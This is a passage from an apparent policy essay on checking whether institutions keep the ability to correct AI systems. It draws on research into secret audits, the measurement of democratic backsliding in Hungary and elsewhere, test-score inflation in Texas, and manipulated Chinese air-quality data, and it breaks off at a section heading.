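Plants also cut their emissions under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimated fall, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

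The engineers took those measurements about six months after the last audit visit. This is the best evidence among the three studies that better behaviour can outlast a check. However, six months is a short time, and the plants may have expected the new system to continue.

Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together, so the experiment cannot show what the rechecks would have achieved alone. They think the effect would have been weak, because plants could still have hired lenient auditors. Two smaller findings suggest that both the pay and the rechecks mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after an unexpected recheck at one of their plants. The researchers randomised neither change, so this evidence is weaker than the main results. They warn that over a longer period the engineers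 might begin to collude with the auditors.

The regulator's willingness to act probably mattered as well. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water at least once for breaking the rules. If the regulator had always ignored accurate reports, plants would have had much less reason to change.

The closest equivalent in AI oversight would be to reopen closed cases at the welfare agency and ask an independent examiner to decide them again without seeing the AI system's recommendation. The agency could not choose the examiner, and its reviewers could not take more care over cases they had already closed. But errors would be harder to measure than the dust in a boiler's exhaust, because two competent examiners may disagree about a benefit claim. The auditors would need to send some cases to two examiners and count an error only when the original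 decision differs from the one both examiners reached.

A hidden or unannounced audit checks the tracked figures themselves. It differs from a held-out measure, which gives a separate reading with no stakes attached, and from a seeded-error drill, in which the testers know the right answers because they planted the errors.

### Secrecy and the right to object

Secret audits meant to protect a society's ability to correct its institutions would perversely create a new institution that nobody outside could correct. Citizens can challenge a published inspection if the inspectors visited the wrong office, used a poor method or ignored what they found, but not an audit they do not know about. A government could aim secret checks at a regulator that had criticised it, abandon those that embarrassed ministers, or boast of audits that never took place. Auditors would also be reading the files of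 benefit claimants who had no say in it.

A hidden audit can work even when much of its procedure is public. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) considered inspections that can raise false alarms. They argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party will comply if the inspector announces the procedure beforehand. The EPA's mistake was to publish the sampling days. It could have published the sampling rate without harm. In Gujarat, the auditors knew the rate and could respond to it.

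A monitoring body could therefore divide its information according to when it has to become public:

| Information | When it becomes public |
|---|---|
| Legal powers, audit rate and penalties | Before the year begins |
| Number of audits started, finished and abandoned | Every quarter |
| Detailed method for choosing and judging cases | Sealed before the year begins, opened with the results |
| Offices and cases examined, with the findings | On a date fixed by law |
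| An error that harmed someone | As soon as auditors confirm it, to the person affected |

A public random draw suits audits of finished work. The agency could submit a numbered list of the month's closed cases, and the auditors could draw 59 numbers in front of journalists, using dice or a lottery machine. Neither side could control which cases were chosen, and no one would need to trust the auditors' account of the draw. An office could still leave its worst cases off the list, so auditors should compare it with another record, such as the agency's payments, and contact some claimants directly. If the draw determines a future visit, auditors have to hold it in private and prove later that it was fair.

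A monitoring body can seal its plan before a check so that it can later prove the plan was not changed. It writes down which offices it will visit, what it will count as an error and how it will analyse the results, then leaves a copy with a court. Alternatively, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the document, which is a short code that anyone who has the text can calculate. Changing a single word produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to an unknown text. When the body releases the document, readers can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the original.

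If a document contains only the name of one of 200 offices, an official could calculate the code for each name and see which one matches, so the body has to add a long string of random characters before it calculates the code. The law should also require the body to open every plan it has sealed, because otherwise it could seal several and open only the one with convenient results. Sealing proves only that the body did not change its method afterwards, and the method may still be poor.

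The publication date also needs to be set in advance, because a body that promises to publish "when it is safe" may never do so. A six-month limit that only a judge could extend would protect most continuing audits. Offices should be able to see the findings and reply before publication. People harmed by an error cannot wait that long, because someone who has wrongly lost a benefit may miss the appeal deadline. Telling them at once may reveal the audit, but this usually harms the audit less than waiting would harm the claimant.

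Penalties can discourage candour, as Bevan and Hood feared would happen in hospitals. Penalties should therefore apply to errors that the office concealed or had no serious means of finding, and not to errors it had already reported. The formula for deterrence still works under this rule because an honest report brings no penalty.

These safeguards depend on the auditors being independent, but governments can capture them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines one possible route, the contracts that Chinese cities sign with the firms assigned to run their air-monitoring stations.

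### What auditors can check in secret

A secret audit needs many similar acts that leave records, in enough places that nobody knows which will be checked. Human review of an AI system's decisions meets these conditions well, but most indicators that describe a whole society do not.

| Indicator | Can auditors check it in secret? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Yes | Decide a random sample of closed cases again |
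| Time to correct known errors | Yes | Have outsiders report real errors and time the repairs |
| Number of appeals | Mostly | Send trained applicants to try the procedure |
| Regulator staffing | Partly | Compare a sample of posts with the work their holders do |
| Work without the AI system | Only the date | Arrive unannounced |
| Human share of decisive coalitions | Partly | Trace who drew up a random sample of shortlists |
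| Labour's share of national income | Only the underlying data | Recheck a sample of employers' returns |
| Power of elections to change policy | No | Study the public record |

These are judgements about what is practical, since no monitoring body has tried these methods. Some of the methods also have drawbacks. Trained applicants take up time that officials would otherwise spend on real appeals, and they need clear legal authority to use false identities.

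Sampling also fails when there are few cases. A cabinet may make only a dozen important decisions a year about where the state will rely on AI. A random check of three would probably miss a single bad one, so it is better to examine all 12 openly, with parliament and the press able to question the findings. No one could secretly test whether a country can reverse such a decision, either. Staging a false national emergency to see how parliament responds would deceive the public and might make people less willing to act in a real one.

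Secret audits are most useful for testing the routine parts of a society's ability to correct itself, such as whether reviewers notice errors and whether offices fix them. An agency could pass every one of these audits by correcting individual cases promptly and still keep the AI system that causes the errors, because no minister is able or willing to replace it.

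## Expert judgement and qualitative review

Random sampling works for auditing closed benefit cases, but not for assessing whether a country could replace an AI system that its ministers depend on. That takes a qualitative review, in which people study the laws, the officeholders and how they behave, then form a reasoned judgement without a fixed scoring formula. Political scientists have long used expert judgement to rate democracies. Their ratings are probably the closest existing thing to a measure of a society's ability to correct itself, because they cover whether voters can remove a government, courts can stop it and journalists can expose its mistakes.

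### A state that passes every item

Scheppele (2013) argued in *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* that a checklist can miss the loss of those powers entirely. Her example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán. His party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the party-list vote in 2010 and received 68 per cent of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. Within three years Hungary had a new constitution and more than 400 new laws.

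Each change had a respectable defence. Parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and let the governing party choose new ones without opposition votes. It lengthened the terms of the heads of the audit office, the prosecution service, the media board and the election commission, which looked like a way to protect their independence, and then filled the posts with party loyalists. It lowered the retirement age for judges in the name of modernisation, which removed much of the courts' leadership. To reduce backlogs, it let the head of a new judicial office move any case to any court.

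Scheppele calls the system Fidesz built in Hungary a "Frankenstate", a monster assembled from parts of healthy democracies. When critics objected to a rule, Fidesz pointed to another democracy with the same rule. Scheppele repeated her criticism of checklists later in 2013 in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate*.

An invented example shows how the combination goes unnoticed. Countries A, B and C are sound democracies, and each lacks one of the usual checks on government.

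| Country | Second chamber | Court that can strike down laws | Independent audit office | Contested elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | No | No | No | Yes |

Every feature of country D also exists in A, B or C, so D passes a rule-by-rule test. But A, B and C each have three checks left, while D has only its elections. A reviewer could discover this by asking who can stop a government decision and who appointed them.

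The same thing could happen in a welfare agency where the AI supplier drafts the options, one official approves them, and appeals go to the department that bought the system. Each arrangement is common enough, but together they leave nobody outside the project who can stop it.

A formula can partly account for how features combine. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts to rate specific features of countries. According to Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), V-Dem's electoral index is the average of an additive and a multiplicative index, both built from the same five components. In a simplified version with equal weights, a country that scores 0.8 on all five components gets 0.8 by adding, 0.33 by multiplying and 0.56 overall. A country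 that scores 1 on four components and 0 on the fifth also gets 0.8 by adding, but 0 by multiplying and 0.4 overall. Multiplying therefore penalises a country that lacks an essential component, but only if the experts notice that it is missing.

Reading the laws together may still not be enough. The American Interest's *What's Wrong with Hungary* (2012) attributed the danger more to how the government used its powers, and to the return of an old political culture, than to how those powers were formally allocated. If that is right, reviewers also have to watch what officials do with their powers.

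### What Little and Meng counted

Average expert ratings of the world's democracies fell during the 2010s. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng looked for a similar decline in measures that require little judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. They reasoned that leaders who ban opponents or control the media usually do so to stay in power. If more leaders were succeeding at this, ruling parties should be winning more often and by larger margins.

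| What they counted | Global trend |
|---|---|
| Elections that the ruling party lost | No clear change since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Slightly down |
| Legal opposition parties and a choice on the ballot (scale of 0 to 1) | From about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, dismissal and succession | Flat or slightly up |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits | 60 attempts in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, with no clear trend |
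| Journalists in jail for their work | Up since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Down since about 2008 |

The index is the average of 12 measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 2020 it was almost as high as it had ever been. When countries were weighted by population, it fell from about 2018, but that result depended heavily on India and China.

Little and Meng accept that democracy had declined in some countries, such as Hungary, but they dispute the claim of a global decline, which is small even in the expert ratings. They later calculated, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), that wrongly lowering ten countries' scores by a fifth of the scale would lower the average of 200 countries by only a hundredth of the scale. Ten real declines of that size would be just as hard to see in the average. A monitoring body that published only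 an average for 200 agencies could therefore miss ten that were losing the ability to correct their AI systems.

### Harsher experts or subtler rulers

Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap between the ratings and the counts. In their model of biased experts, everyone who rates countries receives a common shock to the information they use, for example because newspapers report more attacks on democracy. Then

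change in average rating = real change + change in shared bias

Recruiting more experts does not correct for a shift in standards that they all share. If individual experts typically err by 10 points in either direction, the average of five has a typical error of about 4.5 points and the average of 100 has a typical error of 1. But if all of them become 3 points harsher, both averages fall by 3 points. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time.

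In Little and Meng's other model, a leader chooses between blatant and subtle attacks on democracy. Leaders may switch to subtle ones because the penalty for being caught has risen or because they have become more skilled. The counts would then miss attacks that experts can still notice. Little and Meng doubt this account because a higher penalty should reduce attacks overall, and greater skill should produce more election victories, which the data do not show. They conclude that bias probably explains at least some of the gap, but accept that both explanations could be partly true.

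Little and Meng acknowledge a weakness in the argument from election results. Suppose a ruling party would win 45 per cent of the vote in a fair contest and adds 6 points by controlling television. Ten years later, after governing badly, it would win only 40 per cent, so it adds 11 points by the same means. It gets 51 per cent both times, although the manipulation has nearly doubled. Little and Meng know of no evidence that governments have become less popular in this way, but a stable rate of victory does not rule it out.

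### What the counts leave out

Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom run V-Dem, object that many of these measures reach their maximum too easily. On one scale, a legislature gets top marks for competition if several parties win seats and the largest has less than 75 per cent of them. Hungary's legislature would have met that standard when Fidesz held 68 per cent of the seats, which was enough to rewrite the constitution.

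The most striking example from critics of Little and Meng's combined index is China, which scored a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, largely because its constitution limited leaders' terms and most of the other measures had no data for it. Turkey got its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng answer that they had warned against using the index to score individual countries, since they built it only to summarise global trends.

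That answer does not account for the missing data. At least a quarter of the measures are missing in 43 per cent of country-years. Knutsen and colleagues found that gaps were more common where V-Dem recorded a decline, so the average may leave out the countries that matter most. But their test uses V-Dem's own ratings to identify those countries, so it is weaker evidence if the ratings are biased.

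Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries and also campaigns for political rights, defended its ratings in Gorokhovskaia's *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024). Its scores for elections had barely changed, which agrees with Little and Meng's counts. Most of the decline was in civil liberties, especially freedom of expression. Judged by the number of journalists murdered, press freedom in Russia would seem to have improved, because 31 died before 2010 and six afterwards, but by then independent Russian media existed only abroad. In Nicaragua, two journalists had been murdered since 1993 and two were in prison, but in 2021 the government had overseen the closure of 20 independent news outlets and seized newspapers' ink and paper. Freedom House gave the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom.

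Little and Meng ask why leaders who have weakened these rights are not staying in power longer. Perhaps voters punish them for trying. Gorokhovskaia replies that censorship harms people even if the censor loses the next election. Censorship also weakens a country's ability to correct itself, because a country that can change its government every four years but cannot learn of mistakes in between will correct them slowly.

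In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict expert ratings from 26 easily observed facts, mostly about elections, in 167 countries. They trained it only on data from before 2000, when few people talked about democratic backsliding, and then used it to predict how the experts of that period would have rated later years.

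| Rating, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Last year compared | Actual average | Predicted average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's electoral index | 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.048 |
| Polity, an older academic index | 2018 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0 |
| Freedom House | 2022 | 0.526 | 0.641 | 0.115 |

The predictions for V-Dem also declined, but only from 0.553 in 2017 to 0.542 in 2022. Weitzel and colleagues therefore think "stasis" describes the world better than backsliding. The Freedom House gap opened at about the time the organisation reworded some of its questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23. The new method may well be better, but readers cannot safely compare scores from before and after the change.

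### Do the experts share a mood?

Researchers have run several tests for the pessimism that Little and Meng suspect among experts. Knutsen and colleagues reasoned that if experts had simply become gloomier, ratings should have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Gloomier experts might also lower their old scores, which V-Dem allows them to revise. Fewer than 1.4 per cent had changed any score since 2019, and those who did had not consistently lowered them.

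Both tests are indirect. Pessimism could affect experts' scores most where the evidence is ambiguous, which would produce an uneven decline, and busy experts may never revisit old scores even if they would now score differently. Little and Meng welcome the tests but say that neither addresses the possibility they raised, that experts' standards shifted together.

V-Dem researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working that year, and 88 per cent thought democracy had declined around the world over the past decade. Experts who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about the country they knew best, but they may have been generalising from that country.

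To test whether pessimism about the world makes experts more pessimistic about their own country, the researchers asked a random half of them about the world first and the other half about their own country first. The survey also asked whether restaurants in the country had improved, as a topic unrelated to democracy. The scale ran from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

| Trend in the expert's own country | Asked about it first | Asked about the world first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
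|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Asking experts to think about the state of the world made them less enthusiastic about restaurants, but it had no statistically significant effect on how they judged democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their general mood out of judgements about their own subject. The result is only weakly reassuring, because the interval for democracy includes a fall of 0.11, which is larger than the estimated effect on restaurants. One survey question can also hardly reproduce the effect of ten years of alarming news, which experts in both groups had already read.

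Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings they had submitted to V-Dem. On a scale from −1 to 1, their model predicts an average change of −0.03 in the ratings related to liberal democracy for experts as gloomy about the world as these were, and 0.04 for experts who were equally cheerful. The researchers call this difference small, which it is relative to the full scale, but the average change these experts had recorded between 2012 and 2023 was itself only −0.03. The comparison cannot show whether gloom lowered the ratings or whether experts who saw more decline at home became gloomy about the world. If gloom did lower the ratings, even a modest bias could account for much of the recorded decline.

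### What a divergence can tell a monitoring body

Suppose a welfare agency's override rate has stayed at 5 per cent for four years, while reviewers who read its files have lowered their rating of its oversight from 7 out of 10 to 5. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion Consortium, 2025) describes a trade-off between subjective measures, which are more open to bias, and objective ones, which may miss what is hard to measure. The monitoring body therefore has good reason to investigate, but it cannot tell from the gap alone whether to trust the override rate or the reviewers.

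| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have become harsher | They also give old files lower marks than earlier reviewers did |
| Failures have moved to something nobody counts | A new count of that conduct gets worse too |
| Someone is gaming or falsifying the count | Other records of the same events disagree with it |
| The count and the rating cover different things | They agree once both are limited to the same narrow matter |

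The democracy debate includes a case of the last kind, since Freedom House and Little and Meng agreed fairly closely about elections. The debate also shows how easily people accept the explanation that suits them. An agency will say its reviewers have become prejudiced, and the reviewers will say the agency has learned to hide things.

Weitzel and colleagues caution that their model tests whether ratings are consistent over time and cannot show which ratings are valid. Hungary is among the countries where V-Dem's experts reported a worse trend than the observable facts predicted. The experts may have been too pessimistic, or they may have noticed something that election data could not show.

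A count and a panel of reviewers can both miss the same failure, particularly if the agency under review supplies the evidence for both, so their agreement does not prove that self-correction is working.

### How an office can manage its reviewers

People who cannot change a reviewer's opinion directly can still influence what the reviewer sees. When courts ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges, the government returned the judges to the bench but not to their leadership posts. A visitor checking for compliance would have found them back at work. Scheppele also describes a government that hired public relations firms on several continents and whose officials said "all the right things" in English.

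An agency can stage a review visit without lying, by putting its most careful staff on duty and having its best files ready. Arriving unannounced makes this harder, but the agency may still choose which rooms, screens and cases the reviewers see. Reviewers should make those choices themselves and leave time to look at things nobody planned to show them.

The choice of witnesses matters just as much. Suppose ten of an office's 40 staff would say that human review has become a formality. A reviewer who picks six people at random has about an 85 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of them. If the manager picks the six, the chance may be close to zero, and the reviewer will report that everyone interviewed was satisfied. Random selection does not help if staff are afraid to talk, so reviewers also need private interviews, protection for the people who speak to them and some contact with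 former employees, over whom the manager has less power.

Reviewers can also come to depend on access. Gorokhovskaia reports that governments deliberately restrict information through censorship, digital controls and the arrest of activists, and that worries about missing or unreliable data come up in every annual review. A company that lets researchers examine its AI system under a voluntary agreement has a milder form of this power, because the researchers know that a harsh report may end their access. A legal right to enter and see documents would reduce this pressure. Where no such right exists, the monitoring body should publish each refusal as a finding.

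Experts can also face pressure to make problems look worse than they are. Weitzel and colleagues point out that alarm about democracy arguably brings attention and funding to the people who study it. Campaigners who want an AI system withdrawn may send reviewers its ten worst decisions out of 10,000. Those decisions may deserve correction, but reviewers cannot tell from them how often the system fails.

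### Reasons, dissent and fixed cases

Written reasons make a judgement easier to challenge. Freedom House has published an explanation with every score change since 2018. It changes a score only if an event, or the culmination of a gradual change, occurred during the year. The change must have actually happened, not just been proposed, and there must be evidence of its effect. These rules guard against ratings based on mood, but they also cause delay. A slow decline may produce no event for years, and by the time its effects are clear, the people who could have reversed it may be gone. A warning regime could require less evidence to open an inquiry than to change a score.

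Reviewers should record their own ratings before they discuss them, and the monitoring body should publish the disagreements. V-Dem publishes each expert's scores and reports a wider range of uncertainty where experts disagree. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. This is a sensible protection against carelessness, but it may also discount the first expert to notice a hidden problem, whose ratings may look careless. If four reviewers give an agency 7 and the fifth gives it 2, the average is 6, which may not cause concern. The fifth reviewer's reasons may be more useful than the average, since that person may have spoken to someone the others did not meet.

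Changing the reviewers prevents them from growing too close to the people they assess, but replacing them all at once makes the new ratings hard to compare with the old. In another test by Weitzel and colleagues, Freedom House's scores departed sharply from the model's predictions in the early 1990s, around the time its original analyst left after rating countries alone for many years. A panel that replaces a third of its members each year would always have enough experienced reviewers to compare with the new ones.

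Anchoring vignettes help to measure changes in reviewers' standards. They are short descriptions of invented cases that every reviewer rates along with the real ones. Suppose the panel rated a vignette 6 out of 10 four years ago and the current panel rates it 5. If the welfare agency's rating fell from 7 to 5 over the same period, about one point of the fall probably reflects harsher standards and the other a real decline. This assumes that reviewers are equally harsh towards invented and real cases. The monitoring body needs to replace some vignettes, because reviewers who remember their earlier answers may repeat them.

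A vignette contains all the relevant facts, so it cannot reveal a bias that comes from hearing more bad news about real agencies. Mixing old files with new ones and removing the dates would partly address this, although a reviewer may recognise a well-known case. V-Dem does something similar without hiding the dates. Since 2020 it has asked new experts who rate recent years to also score selected earlier dates, going back to 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer history.

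Narrow questions also limit the influence of mood. V-Dem's experts rate specific matters such as election violence rather than "democracy" as a whole, and Little and Meng expect specific questions to produce less disagreement and less bias. Relying too heavily on such questions would bring back the checklist that Scheppele criticised, in which each reviewer approves one part without anyone examining the whole. A panel could answer the narrow questions first, then write a separate judgement of how the parts work together. If the answers and the judgement conflicted, the panel would have to explain why.

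### Hungary after 2026

In 2013 Scheppele wrote that governments like Orbán's left anyone trying to challenge the distribution of power with "hopeless odds". Orbán won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022 but lost in 2026. Hungary is a rare case in which experts judged that a country had largely lost its means of correction and voters later removed the government in an election.

One reading is that the experts were too pessimistic. Elections remained a real check, as the simpler counts suggested, and a rating that treated Hungary as almost beyond repair would have been wrong. More cautious judgements have proved more accurate. Halmai (2018), in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, thought the government had significantly weakened the rule of law without restoring a single-party or police state. In the newsletter that carried Scheppele's essay, the political scientist Grigore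 Pop-Eleches warned against using words like "dictatorship" too early, in case nobody listened when such words were needed.

The other reading is that the experts were right about the damage and the defeat shows only that it was incomplete. The defeat took 16 years to come, in a country where voters had re-elected a governing party only once in the first five elections after communism. Scheppele had also allowed that the opposition might win "against all odds". Her more specific forecast was that, after such a win, Orbán's appointees would still hold every office that had to approve a new government's actions. A budget council of loyalists, for example, could veto any budget that added to the debt. If parliament then missed the deadline for passing one, the president could call new elections. In terms of the control loop, the 2026 vote was a decision that still had to take effect before it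 could correct anything.

A rough calculation shows how little one defeat can settle. Suppose the government had the same chance of losing each of the four elections.

| Chance of losing any one election | Chance of three wins followed by a loss |
|---|---|
| 2% (nearly hopeless for the opposition) | 2% |
| 20% (heavily tilted) | 10% |
| 33% (about the world average in the 2000s) | 10% |
| 75% (close to Hungary's record before 2010) | 1% |

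The results are evidence against the claim that the opposition had almost no chance, and against the idea that nothing had changed since 2010. They are not enough to tell a heavily tilted contest from an ordinary one. The calculation is crude, because Orbán's chances surely varied and a weak opposition can lose fair elections. The warnings may also have affected the outcome by alerting voters or foreign governments, in which case they were useful even if the worst did not happen.

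Reviewers of AI oversight could make their judgements less ambiguous by giving separate forecasts with probabilities. "This country has lost the ability to correct itself" is hard to test. "The opposition has a 10 per cent chance of winning the next election" and "a new government would be unable to pass a budget in its first year" are separate claims, and the first could be wrong even if the second is right. For an AI system, reviewers could estimate how likely a minister is to order its withdrawal within five years and, if that happens, how likely the agency using it is to be working without it a year later.

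## Testing whether an indicator still tracks corrective capacity

A forecast that a minister will withdraw an AI system may take five years to prove right or wrong, but a monitoring body needs to know much sooner whether its indicators still track corrective capacity. It can compare an indicator with a held-out measure that has no rewards or penalties attached, look for signs of manipulation in the data, or plant errors and see whether anyone corrects them. A comparison can show that something is wrong, and signs of manipulation may help explain what. Planting errors is harder to arrange but gives the strongest evidence, because it tests correction directly.

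An indicator needs to be checked again once it has consequences. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) credits Koretz and Hamilton with showing that evidence gathered under low stakes cannot justify using a test for accountability. People had no reason to game the test when researchers collected that evidence.

### Comparing the indicator with a held-out measure

In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass state tests to graduate, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state scores with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test taken by samples of pupils that had no consequences for Texas schools.

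Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on NAEP by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the country as a whole. Gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations. The gap between black and white pupils grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test to about half the size of the NAEP gap. Texas did gain more than the rest of the country in fourth-grade mathematics, but the state test still showed a much larger improvement than NAEP.

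Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. A school's average on the state tests had almost no relation to its results on the other three, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. The schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions. They did not establish why the state scores rose so much, but they thought narrow preparation was a plausible reason. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much the same.

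People can also disagree about what a held-out measure shows. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how two RAND teams seemed to contradict each other in 2000. One celebrated the Texas gains on NAEP, while Klein's team found most of them ordinary. The teams had asked different questions and used different methods.

### Why the whole gap is not gaming

Suppose a welfare agency's published oversight score rises from 50 to 70 over three years, while a held-out score rises from 50 to 55. All of the 15-point difference could arise without any faking, so it doesn't prove that the agency gamed the published score.

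For example, the published score might measure only how well reviewers check benefit refusals, while the held-out score averages four duties, including that one. If reviewers really improve by 20 points at checking refusals and not at all at the other three duties, the held-out score rises by 20 ÷ 4 = 5 points. The agency would be wrong to say its oversight had improved by 20 points, but the published score would be accurate.

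*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) distinguishes reallocation, in which teachers move time towards the content a test covers, from coaching, which exploits incidental details of the test. One preparation book advised pupils in Massachusetts to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers. Pupils who do this may get the answer right without understanding the theorem. Reallocation makes the total score misleading, and coaching makes the score on a single topic misleading as well.

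Other explanations for the gap need checking as well:

- **Chance.** If each of the four readings typically errs by 3 points, the difference between the two rises typically errs by 6. A gap of 15 is 2.5 times that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it but could account for part of it.
- **Effort.** People may try less hard when nothing depends on the result. This does not affect the trend if their effort stays equally low, but it does if they lose interest over time.
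- **Who is measured.** An office can raise its score by leaving out difficult cases. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded more pupils with disabilities over time, so even its modest NAEP gains may be too high.
- **Scale.** A point on one measure may represent more improvement than a point on the other, which is why researchers convert test scores to standard deviations.

The gap can also understate the problem. If the agency has found a trick that raises both scores by 5 points, the gap stays the same even though its oversight has not improved.

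### Growth figures and light at night

A gap between an indicator and a held-out measure is stronger evidence of manipulation when it is largest where people have most to gain from a false figure. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used night-time light seen by satellite as a held-out measure of economic growth. Countries usually become brighter as their economies grow, and governments would struggle to fake the light. Across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, the same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent becomes 2.7. Over 21 years, the economy would grow by 52 per cent at the true rate, but official figures would show 75 per cent.

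Martinez tested whether the gap had an innocent explanation, such as growth in autocracies coming from industries that produce less light. Differences in economic structure, urbanisation and access to electricity did not explain it. In an earlier draft, Martinez also found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid, when its government no longer gained from looking poor. In an interview, Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says the exaggeration is concentrated in government spending and public investment and absent from foreign trade, where other countries' records would expose it.

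The estimate is an average, so it cannot show that any one autocracy falsified its accounts. It also relies on Freedom House's ratings to identify autocracies. A monitoring body could still copy the approach by checking whether the gap between an agency's tracked and held-out scores widens just before a budget decision or contract renewal.

### Audit questions inside the test

Separate tests like NAEP may be infrequent, use a different scale or cover different people, and those who take them may not try hard. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose "self-monitoring assessments", which mix audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. Some audit questions cover important content that the test usually omits. Others cover the usual content in an unfamiliar way, such as a question on Pythagoras' theorem whose answer is not a whole number. If pupils do much better on the familiar questions than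 on the audit questions, their teachers may have prepared them too narrowly.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried the idea in New York State. They already knew scores there were inflated, because the average on the state's eighth-grade mathematics test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as its NAEP average had in the four years spanning that period. They checked whether the gap between success on ordinary questions and on audit questions was larger for pupils whose teachers had most reason to coach them, such as pupils who had narrowly missed the pass mark the year before. The gap alone would not have been enough evidence of inflation, because the audit questions might just have been harder.

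It was larger in many of the trials, but several found no effect. Most of the trials used few audit questions and some used few pupils, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The results suggest that embedded questions can detect inflation, but that failing to detect it is weak evidence that there is none.

A monitoring body could add a few unfamiliar cases to the ordinary workload of people who review an AI system. The reviewers would not know which cases were audits, so they would have no reason to try less hard on them. This method would not detect an office that keeps its worst cases out of the sample.

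### Traces of manipulation in the data

When no good held-out measure exists, an analyst can look for patterns that would be unlikely if the figures were reported honestly. From 2001 to 2010, Chinese cities reported their own air quality, and the central government counted their "blue-sky days", days when an air pollution index was at or below 100. In the second half of that period, a city earned 20 points towards its environmental grade if more than 85 per cent of its days qualified and none if fewer than 30 per cent did. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. The results also affected officials' chances of promotion.

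A city with pollution just above the limit could gain a blue-sky day by reporting slightly less. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for a sudden drop in the number of days at the cut-off. Suppose a city reports 60 days in a narrow band just below the limit and 30 in a band of the same width just above it. In simplified form, the test is to calculate ln 30 − ln 60 = −0.69 and check whether chance could explain a drop that large. A city can push many readings below the limit by closing factories for a day, but no city can control its air precisely enough to produce a sharp break exactly at the limit.

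Ghanem and Zhang found such a break in the figures for coarse particles in 61 of 111 cities, including Beijing but not Shanghai. Only five or six would be expected by chance. They found no similar evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day qualified. Suspicious reports were also more likely on clear days with little wind, when false figures would be harder to notice. Cities could have discarded the worst hours and blamed faulty equipment, because a daily average for particles required only 12 hours of readings.

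*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* examined 37 cities and found that the break grew after 2003, when the number of blue-sky days began to count towards a national award. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

A scoring formula can also create a break in honest data. Each point of China's index covered about three times as much sulphur dioxide just above 100 as just below it, so even honest reports would show a sudden rise in days per point at 100. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by testing the original concentrations.

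### What automatic monitors revealed

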